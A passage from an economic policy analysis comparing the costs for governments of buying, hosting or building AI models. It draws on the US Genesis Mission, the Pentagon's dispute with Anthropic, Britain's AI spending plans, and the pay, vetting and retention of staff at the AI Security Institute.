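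Companies were involved almost from the start. On 18 December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and AMD. Such memorandums usually set out intentions and don't oblige anyone to spend money. The signatories had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The department also said that the mission's products would be "architecture-agnostic". If that means they will work with different suppliers' technology, it should be harder for any one company to dictate terms to the department later.

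By July 2026, a formal consortium included all 17 of the U.S. Department of Energy's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The department announced that its partners had committed more than $800 million in support (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), and the total reported later was $2.4 billion.

These contributions aren't comparable to a public budget of the same size, which the department could spend as it liked. The $800 million covers computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding, and the department gave no breakdown. A company that donates $100 million of credits at its normal prices gives up much less than $100 million, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle. It may also gain a customer who is used to its products. The contributions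 are still useful to scientists.

The department's own models are mostly specialised. Its laboratories train models for particular fields, such as materials and fusion, and "surrogates", which are fast approximations of slow scientific simulations. They have data for this work that no company has. For general reasoning, the department relies on companies' models and adapts some of them to its own work. A factsheet from April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes the mission's agents as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry".

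That seems a sensible division of labour and roughly what economic theory would recommend, but it leaves the department dependent on its suppliers. One of them, Anthropic, still contributes to the mission despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

Genesis-Science-1, the department's open-weight project with Arcee, could reduce this dependence a little. It will be the first in a planned series. Arcee is a small American company that does everything from data preparation to deployment. Universities, laboratories and companies can offer scientific text, code, tests and worked examples by experts. Each offer goes through a department-governed review of its scientific fit, legal rights, readiness and ease of integration before final selection (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Organisations can also offer complete open-weight models if their origin is clear.

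The launch announcement doesn't give the model's size, training budget or test results, so Arcee's earlier work is the best guide to its likely scale. Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifth of the figure for Apertus. Arcee says developing its Trinity models cost about $20 million. Genesis-Science-1 might be very good at scientific work, because its training data will include material that ordinary models never see. But it won't compete with the models that the mission's agents already run on unless the department pays for far more computing power than Arcee has used before.

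### Did the Pentagon start building its own models?

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that the Pentagon was developing its own language models to replace Anthropic's. If true, this would be the clearest case so far of a government switching from buying AI to building it because of a dispute with a supplier.

The reports seem to have read too much into an interview. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models). He spoke of bringing them into government-owned environments, but a model can run there without the government having trained it. The same article says that the department was trying to install a different model, which sounds like one that already existed. "Developing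 alternatives" to a supplier can mean lining up other suppliers, which the department then appears to have done.

Timing also counts against the stronger reading. A department starting from nothing in March would have needed chips, data and a research team before it could begin training, so nobody who needed a replacement during a war would choose that route first.

The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to switch suppliers. Stanley said that it would take more than a month to *start* moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran. So the Pentagon had become fairly dependent on one company, even though several rivals sold comparable models. Running models on government machines would reduce this dependence somewhat, because a supplier would find it harder to cut off access. But it wouldn't let the Pentagon improve the model, and the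 department would still have to negotiate with whoever made the next one.

### Britain's plans

The dispute in Washington worried other governments too, because an American order can cut them off from a model they rely on. In October 2026, George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued that the UK needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that others could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Members of Parliament had already warned that the country might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology.

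On 24 October the Treasury published an AI package ahead of the Budget. These are the main items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that bear on building or testing AI:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory | £165 million |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
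| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Extra money for the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |

Nothing in this list pays for a British frontier model. The Sovereign AI Fund invests in private British companies, and most of the remaining money is for testing AI or using it for defence. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the new biosecurity laboratory will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. So the government is buying access to American models for urgent work while trying to build up domestic suppliers for later.

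The UK government is also paying for hardware. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion by 2030 to public computing power. Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, reports that a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan followed in June 2026, with a supercomputer due in 2030. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of what appears to be the same £1.1 billion is for the supercomputer and British chip-making. The largest training runs grew more than twentyfold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, released less than two and a half years apart, so a supercomputer that looks powerful on paper today could be modest by 2030.

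A government can supply the hardware while a private company trains the model. Cosine, a private British company, plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that Cosine has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and other large companies to help. This arrangement is the reverse of Falcon's, in which a state institute trained the model on Amazon's machines.

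The Turing Institute's own proposal is closer to in-house development. Its sovereignty roadmap, from November 2026, recommends a medium-sized British open-weight model. That is much more realistic than trying to match OpenAI, and Apertus suggests that a couple of good universities and a national supercomputer are enough to build one. Such a model could keep some basic services going if an American supplier cut Britain off. It would be a poor substitute for the models that the biosecurity laboratory plans to use, and the government would have to pay for a new version every year or so to keep it useful.

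## What does each route cost?

The European public models had budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on computing alone. The comparison is a little unfair because some of that money went on serving millions of paying users, whom a state laboratory wouldn't have. To estimate what a government would pay, it helps to separate the costs it would have to match from those it could avoid.

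### What a frontier developer pays for

The best public evidence is Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so expenses were about $17.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $9.86 billion of that, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching donations. The remaining $5.7 billion or so included staff, sales and administration.

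These totals don't separate the computing that goes into making models from the computing that serves users. Epoch AI estimated that split for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and share-sale documents for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers:

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
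| Computing for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Chips make up most of the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the up-front cost at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, electrical equipment and construction. If the owner spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI's model puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of which is for servers.

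Electricity would make up roughly 7% of the total yearly cost. A site drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $0.6 billion at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government can offer public land and cheap public power, but these are the inexpensive parts of a data centre, and it would buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

Data is harder to price. A general-purpose model needs books, code and websites as well as government records, and the legal risk can be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A state laboratory would probably have to be more careful about copyright, as the Swiss developers were.

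Computing also tends to cost more under short-term commitments. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing was bought this way, and the company says it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A government that decided to build in a hurry would face the same premium. The cheaper deals require long-term commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of them, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. A government whose legislature approves money one year at a time would find it awkward to sign similar deals.

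Governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that may cost more than they can raise themselves. But an interest rate one percentage point lower would save $380 million a year on a $38 billion data centre, only about 4% of its yearly cost.

### Why one training run is a misleading price

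News stories about a model's cost usually give the price of its final training run, which produces the version people use. Before that run, developers also pay for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

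Going by these companies, all the computing for research costs four to ten times as much as the final runs alone, and staff are an additional expense. A government can't avoid this by planning well, because a developer needs the experiments to find out what to put in the final run.

A lab behind the frontier might avoid some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, though Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu connect MiniMax's share with Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. The data cover three companies and have wide error bars, so it isn't clear how much a follower saves.

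The price also rises every year. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier models' final runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2024. If that continued and a frontier run cost $100 million today, one would cost about $1.4 billion in three years. Anthropic's total computing bill has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. A fixed five-year budget that was enough for a frontier laboratory in the first year would therefore fall far short of paying for one by the last.

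### Three levels of ambition

The estimates below are rough, and the assumptions behind them matter more than the totals.

A testing institute with 200 technical staff would spend $70 million a year on them, at the $350,000 each that the Institute for Progress uses for CAISI. Allowing $20 million for computing and $20 million for offices, security and support brings the total to $110 million. For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists puts the annual budget of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with roughly 700 staff, at about $130 million. A prototype with a few dozen people might cost a few tens of millions. Running the tests costs much less than the staff, at least for now. AISI's hardest cyber test cost hundreds of dollars a run.

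Z.ai's spending is a reasonable guide to the cost of a model some months behind the frontier, since its GLM-5.2 model was only months behind in AISI's cyber tests. Doubling its half-year bill for research computing gives $366 million a year. Assuming this has since tripled, as OpenAI's computing bill did between 2025 and 2026, brings it to $1.1 billion. Doubling Z.ai's staff costs to allow for Western pay gives another $290 million, and serving users and other costs add about $100 million each. The total is $1.6 billion a year. This could well be too low, because Z.ai's figure for research computing excludes hardware it owns, and because a Western government could hardly train on a company's outputs without permission.

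For a frontier developer, the estimate is based on Anthropic's spending on computing. If 60% of that goes to research, as in 2025, research computing costs $24 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Staff and other research costs might add a third, or $8 billion, which is close to the ratio of staff costs to research computing costs at the two Chinese companies. Data and security might add $1 billion, and serving government users $2 billion.

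| Yearly cost | Testing institute | Model some months behind | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $20 million | $1.1 billion | $24 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $90 million | $0.4 billion | $9 billion |
| Serving users | – | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $110 million | $1.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Familiar comparison | A little less than the US National Transportation Safety Board | Roughly CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | About 1.4 times NASA |

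Research's 60% share of computing is the least certain number in the frontier estimate. It implies that serving customers took about 23% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, leaving a margin of 77%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a higher figure. If her 85% measures the same thing, research took about 74% of the computing and a state equivalent would cost about $42 billion. If research took only 40%, the cost would fall to about $24 billion.

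Electric power provides a separate check on the $24 billion estimate. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, that sum pays for about 2.8 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Sixty percent of that would be 3 to 3.6 gigawatts, so the estimate is at least roughly right. To own the 2.8 gigawatts outright, a government would need about $107 billion before it trained anything.

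By the time a new laboratory opened, $35 billion would probably be too little. Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in computing commitments due in the year to September 2027. Applying the same assumptions to that figure gives a total of about $59 billion.

### When building becomes cheaper

A private developer pays a model's fixed cost once and recovers it from all its customers. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, including about 250 that each bring in over $10 million. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon has a ceiling of $200 million, which Anthropic now takes in about every 26 hours. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would cover only 0.6% of the fixed costs in the frontier estimate.

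A government that contracts a private lab pays a small share of the fixed cost, but the price is still well above marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of serving one more user. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its entire computing bill, including research. In 2025, however, investors were paying for a lot of what customers used, and customers can't count on that continuing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

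To compare the routes, let F be the yearly fixed cost of building a model and c the cost of serving one employee with it for a year. Let p be the vendor's price per employee, and S the fixed yearly cost of being a competent buyer, such as testing and contract staff. With Q employees, building costs F + cQ and buying costs S + pQ. Building is cheaper when

Q > (F − S) / (p − c).

If the state can't serve its own model for less than the vendor charges, building one never pays for itself.

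Suppose a government has two million employees, roughly the size of the US federal civilian workforce, and a vendor charges $500 per employee per year for light use (a chat assistant) and $5,000 for heavy use (AI agents doing long tasks). Assume too that serving costs the state 40% of the vendor's price, which is more than the 23% implied for Anthropic because a single customer would leave more chips idle. S is $0.1 billion. The table also includes the option of hosting a downloaded open-weight model, with $0.2 billion a year for testing and adapting it.

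| Yearly cost, two million employees | Fixed cost | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a frontier developer | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Host a downloaded model | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Build a model some months behind | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Build a frontier model | $33 billion | $33.4 billion | $37 billion |

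Buying from a developer is cheaper than building either model when use is light, but with heavy use, building the model some months behind the frontier costs little more than half as much as buying. The break-even point is a licence bill of about $2.3 billion a year, which covers 4.7 million employees at the lower price or 470,000 at the higher one.

A government that builds its own frontier model breaks even only if it would otherwise spend about $55 billion on licences. That is four-fifths of Anthropic's total revenue at its third-quarter pace. No government is likely to spend that much on software for its staff soon, so one that builds a frontier model needs a reason other than saving money.

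For heavy use, the cheaper model is also worse than the vendor's, and the saving would disappear if that model delivered 46% less value. The saving comes from avoiding the vendor's margin, which a government can also do by hosting a downloaded open-weight model. That is cheaper than building a similar one at any volume. Training a model makes sense only if the government can't trust the available open-weight models, expects their developers to stop publishing them, or needs something they can't do.

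Use can grow very quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A government whose bill grew that fast would go from the light-use column almost to the heavy-use column in a year, so it should probably redo this calculation annually with its own figures.

### What a low licence price leaves out

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which does much of the US federal government's central purchasing, announced introductory deals under a programme called OneGov. Agencies could get a year of OpenAI's or Anthropic's chat products for $1 per agency, while Google charged 47 cents. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of the service. At the $500 per employee assumed above, covering two million employees would cost $1 billion a year, so an agency that based its budget on the $1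 price would greatly underestimate its costs.

The Pentagon's $200 million figures can mislead in the opposite direction because they are ceilings, meaning the most the government may spend under each agreement, rather than prices.

Vendors can afford to charge little in the first year partly because customers find it harder to switch later. An agency that changes supplier has to rewrite the software around the model, repeat its security approvals, retrain staff and perhaps run two systems for a while. If switching would cost $300 million and the agency plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $100 million a year more than a rival before switching is worthwhile. The Pentagon's slow start on replacing Anthropic suggests that military users face substantial switching costs.

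An agency that is free to leave its supplier is in a much better position. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave while its own compute commitments remain. Competition is also pushing prices down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. A long fixed-price contract would protect an agency from price increases, but the agency would miss these cuts.

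Public price lists also leave out the cost of secure hosting. Classified work may need a separate data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a 20-megawatt site would cost $170 million a year before any special security. The real figure would probably be higher because the estimate is for a much larger site. An earlier estimate for a 100-megawatt site, based on older servers and prices, was $10.8 million per megawatt. A commercial cloud company can also sell spare capacity to other customers at night, but the owner of a classified site can't. If the chips are busy 30% of the time instead of 60%, each task costs about twice as much.

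The public can also pay twice for the same work. If an agency funds research or supplies data that improves a company's model, and then buys the model at the normal price, taxpayers help pay for development and then pay a price that includes a margin to recover that cost. This could happen with the Genesis Mission, since it combines public data with companies' models. An agency that wants a discount or permanent rights to use the model should ask before it hands over the money or data.

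A government needs to know the seller's costs to judge whether a price is fair. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, criticised a defence bill that would have cut back the cost data contractors must disclose to the Pentagon, because she thought this would make it harder to negotiate reasonable prices. Anthropic's S-1 provides some of this information by showing company-wide costs, but not the cost of providing a particular government service.

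### The case for public AI and the case against

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the United States build public data centres, train and host models on them, organise public data and hire many more AI specialists. These systems would exist alongside private ones. They argue that years of contracting out have left the government dependent on consultants who charge high rates for uneven work, and that in-house staff would cost less and could also judge private products better.

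The figures strongly support spending on expertise. At $100 million a year, it pays for itself if it lets a government negotiate 10% off a $1 billion licence bill, and it would save much more with heavier use. Public hosting also compares well on cost in the worked example. The cost case for training a public model is weaker. Sitaraman and Pascal are mainly concerned with security and independence, though, so one could treat the $1.5 billion fixed cost as an insurance premium. If there were a 5% chance each year of losing access to private models, the public model would need to prevent $30 billion of damage in that event to justify its cost. A downloaded model kept ready as a backup, at $0.2 billion, would need to prevent only $4 billion.

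Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a public model would be a "massive waste of resources". He says the government would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers, politicians would choose its data centre sites, and legislators would add requirements such as union labour or American-made equipment.

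He gives no cost figures for AI, but he is right that frontier projects are expensive. The article is less convincing about smaller projects, which cost what governments routinely spend on a laboratory or an agency. Some political demands may also add less to the cost than he expects. If union labour and a poor choice of site added 20% to everything except the computing hardware, Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre would rise by $2.8 billion, or about 6%. A rule about where the servers came from could cost far more, and so could delay. Servers cost about $5.1 billion a year per gigawatt, so leaving them unused for six months during a dispute over the building would waste about $2.5 billion.

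Both sides cite the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Sitaraman and Pascal use it to show the danger of contracting out, while Nighohossian uses it to show that government can't build technology. Private contractors built the site under a federal agency that managed them badly, so it's a poor argument against having capable staff in government. Nighohossian's other example, the billions that the US tax agency needed to modernise its computer systems, is more worrying for a public model. A legislature might pay to launch a model and then neglect its replacements, and a model goes out of date much faster than a tax database.

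## Can governments hire and keep the people?

A state-run frontier developer might cost $35 billion a year, and staff would be a small part of that. But hiring them could be harder than buying the chips, because few people know how to train a frontier model and most of them work for a handful of companies. AISI, a government body, has recruited some of these people, though to test models rather than build them.

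### How large is the pay gap?

AISI pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical allowance" to a base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert with a deadline in September 2026, gives these bands:

| Level | Yearly pay | Allowance included in that |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £37,645–£47,645 |
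| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £70,395 |

At level 7 the allowance is almost half of the total. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute advertised a security research post in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465.

The £145,000 ceiling seems stuck. An earlier AISI advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, had the same ceiling but a lower base salary of £68,770. The base has since risen by about 8%, and the top allowance has fallen by the same number of pounds. AISI has little room to raise the ceiling without paying researchers more than the officials above them. Its parent department offered up to £174,000 for the director general responsible for AI (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

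The United States has a similar limit. Federal salaries are usually capped at just under $200,000, and £145,000 is about $195,000. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs joining AI companies frequently receive twice the federal cap in total compensation (roughly $400,000), and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap (roughly $1 million). According to The New York Times, many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

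Suppose that a state laboratory employs 300 researchers and pays each of them $200,000. The yearly gap depends mostly on how many of them are senior:

| Team of 300 | State pay | Company pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new PhDs | $60 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| 200 new PhDs, 100 senior | $60 million | $180 million | $120 million |
| All senior | $60 million | $300 million | $240 million |

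The real gap is probably larger, because a new PhD in government wouldn't start at the cap. A few stars would widen the gap further. If 20 of the mixed team's senior researchers could earn $5 million each, that team's gap would rise from $120 million to $200 million.

A testing institute with 200 technical staff might cost $110 million a year in total, so $120 million would be a large sum for one. But it's only about 0.3% of the estimated cost of a frontier developer. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets. That seems wrong for a government willing to spend $24 billion a year on research computing. The paper's other objection, that existing pay ceilings probably make such salaries impossible, is stronger. A legislature would have to change the law and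 then defend paying people just out of university as much as the president.

### Obstacles besides pay

Governments hire more slowly than AI specialists expect. Specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring into the British civil service. In the United States, the Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* describes recent reforms intended to shorten the ordinary process, but in 2025 agencies were also under a hiring freeze. The federal Office of Personnel Management's *Hiring freeze extension FAQs* told them to leave vacant civilian posts unfilled unless an exemption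 applied, such as the one for national security.

Recruiters may also struggle to recognise good candidates. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify niche technical talent (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). Presumably, a panel that doesn't know a researcher's name can't look up their papers or code. Wallich also mentioned rigid promotion structures, which frustrate people after they join.

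Security clearance takes longer than hiring. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that it takes several months for the American "Secret" level and from six months to over a year for the highest levels. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in America. Past drug use can disqualify or discourage others, which the institute thinks is a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

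Britain is more flexible about nationality. The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers visas and accepts almost all nationalities for technical roles, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But the standard Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, for more sensitive material, usually requires ten. The vetting requirement for one AISI role in chemical and biological research largely restricted it to UK nationals, according to an advert reposted as IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. So AISI can hire an engineer from San Francisco quickly, but that engineer might have to wait two years to see the secret intelligence that would make the work more useful. An institution that trained models on classified data would have this problem with most of its technical staff.

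Researchers at AI companies often hold stock options or restricted shares. These create a conflict of interest if they join the government, because an official who tests or buys a company's products shouldn't profit from its success. Selling can mean giving up a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the body that became AISI. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. New investors would have diluted an early stake, but even so, few people with a mortgage, as Hogarth has, would make that choice. It is also harder to justify for a short government appointment, especially when restrictions on later work can last much longer than the appointment.

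Researchers also want computing power. A testing body can offer enough for experiments on finished models, as AISI does. Some work, though, needs full access to a frontier model's internals or very large training runs, which are easiest to get inside a company. A state that built its own frontier model could offer both, but only after buying the machines and hiring enough people to train the model.

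### How Britain's institute hired anyway

AISI got permission to skip much of the normal hiring process. British civil servants must usually be hired through fair and open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024, AISI's department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

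The Commission and AISI then tried out a class approval, which lets a department make several appointments without asking the Commission about each one, under conditions agreed before the candidates are identified. For AISI, the conditions covered the types of role and the recruitment method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission began with a small number of posts, monitored how AISI used them, and raised the limit as it gained confidence. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

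The exemption also covers senior posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments at a pay band normally used for directors. Several were for research and software engineers, so AISI can pay good engineers as much as senior managers without giving them management duties. All 15 appointments were for 24 months.

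A manager who can skip open competition may hire friends, since AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other. To guard against this, the Commission requires regular reports and publishes the senior appointments. With those safeguards, the risk seems reasonable in return for faster hiring. They would be less reassuring if a government used the same exemption for a laboratory with thousands of staff.

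The AI Security Institute attributes some of its appeal to a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". Unusually, the institute splits its leadership between two people. *Director AISI*, its advert for one of the two jobs, describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders of about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The chief research officer runs the science, while the director handles policy, national security and operations. A researcher can therefore have a boss who understands the work, while someone else deals with ministers.

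The institute also offers benefits that money can't easily buy: early access to several companies' models, influence over government decisions, and the freedom to publish and choose research without pressure to sell a product. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he moved partly because coordination is important and lacks resources.

Early access to new models helps the institute attract staff, but that access is less secure than it used to be. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute lost it for 17 days after the White House asked companies to withhold new models in September 2026. A longer interruption would make the institute less appealing to work for and less able to test models.

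It isn't clear how much of this appeal would transfer to a state laboratory that builds frontier models. People who take a large pay cut to make AI safer may not want to take one to make it more powerful, particularly for an army or an intelligence agency. Secrecy would also limit what they could publish. But such a laboratory might attract people who care about national defence and have no interest in testing models built by others. It is hard to estimate from AISI's record how many such people there are.

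### How long do people stay?

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many people leave AISI each year or how many of them go to AI companies. The public cases don't suggest that many people return to the labs. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls AISI his favourite job to date, but he decided to leave after about two years for family reasons and start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wallich also went to an American nonprofit.

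Others have stayed in government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and a former head of OpenAI's governance team, became its vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A former director of the institute became the department's interim director general for AI.

These few cases are a biased sample, because senior people's moves get announced while an engineer who joins OpenAI attracts no attention. AISI's many 24-month appointments are better evidence of how long people stay. Some people will renew or move to permanent posts, but many seem to regard the job as a "tour of duty", as several staff told The New York Times.

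Short stays make slow hiring much more damaging. If people stay for T years on average and each replacement takes d years to arrive, then a fraction d / (T + d) of the posts will be empty at any time. With two-year stays, this is what happens to a team of 300:

| Time to replace someone | Posts empty | New hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3 | 149 |
| Six months | 60 | 120 |
| One year | 100 | 100 |

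A laboratory that had to wait a year for each new person's clearance could easily have a third of its jobs unfilled, though fewer if managers started recruiting before people left. If everyone stayed exactly two years, half the staff would have been there for less than one. That may be tolerable for testing, where a project can take a few months, but it's worse for frontier training, where a team learns from one model what to change in the next.

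Turnover has some benefits too. Recent arrivals from industry know how companies work now, and people who leave take an understanding of government with them. But officials might go easy on a company they hope to join. Britain has rules on civil servants taking outside jobs, and in September 2026 the Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments apply them to staff below the most senior levels.

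### Ways around the rules

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can avoid civil-service pay rules because its operator employs the staff. The Federation of American Scientists considers this a major advantage for AI, and says that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts to get more freedom, despite drastically lower salaries. An FFRDC could offer that freedom and better pay than a university.

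But an FFRDC can pay more only if it has the money. The budget of the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC, is about $186,000 per employee. That covers everything, including offices and computers, and is less than the cap on a federal salary. An FFRDC that wanted frontier researchers would need a much larger budget, which its sponsoring agency would have to defend to legislators. FFRDC status also wouldn't solve the problems of clearances or company shares.

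The US Tech Force is more useful for buying AI than for building it. The federal personnel office launched it in December 2025 with a plan to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two-year terms. It advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, close to the federal cap. Those salaries could attract good software engineers, and an agency with a few of them would be much better at specifying and testing what it buys. The program is unlikely to attract many people who have led a frontier training run, and any who did join would leave after two years.

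Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government, would solve the pay problem if the employer kept paying the person's salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow people and share the cost of their salaries, but not from for-profit companies, which excludes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Agencies can hire individuals from those companies as expert consultants, but can't give them work that regular employees already do. Another hiring route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost. The Institute for Law & AI suggests opening the Act to for-profit companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

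Britain already borrows staff from private firms in a field with similar conflicts of interest. In 2025 its competition regulator borrowed a group of lawyers from law firms, mostly for five months each. Such loans would be harder to arrange in AI because there are only a few frontier companies, and someone on loan from one of them would either be testing their employer's model or learning a rival's secrets. Borrowed staff could safely work on general methods, such as how to design a test, but they would be a poor choice for the core staff of a state laboratory that competes with the company paying them.

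The Institute for Law & AI also proposes a national AI reserve corps for emergencies. Experts would be vetted in advance, train together, and join the government for short periods when needed, with job protections like those of military reservists. The institute also suggests keeping some experts on retainer through contracts. Both ideas deal well with clearance delays because the vetting happens before the crisis. However, a company most needs its own experts during a crisis involving its model, so it might resist releasing them. A reserve would help a government that buys AI respond to emergencies, but training a frontier model requires staff who work more than a few weeks a year.

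### Are mission-driven staff cheaper?

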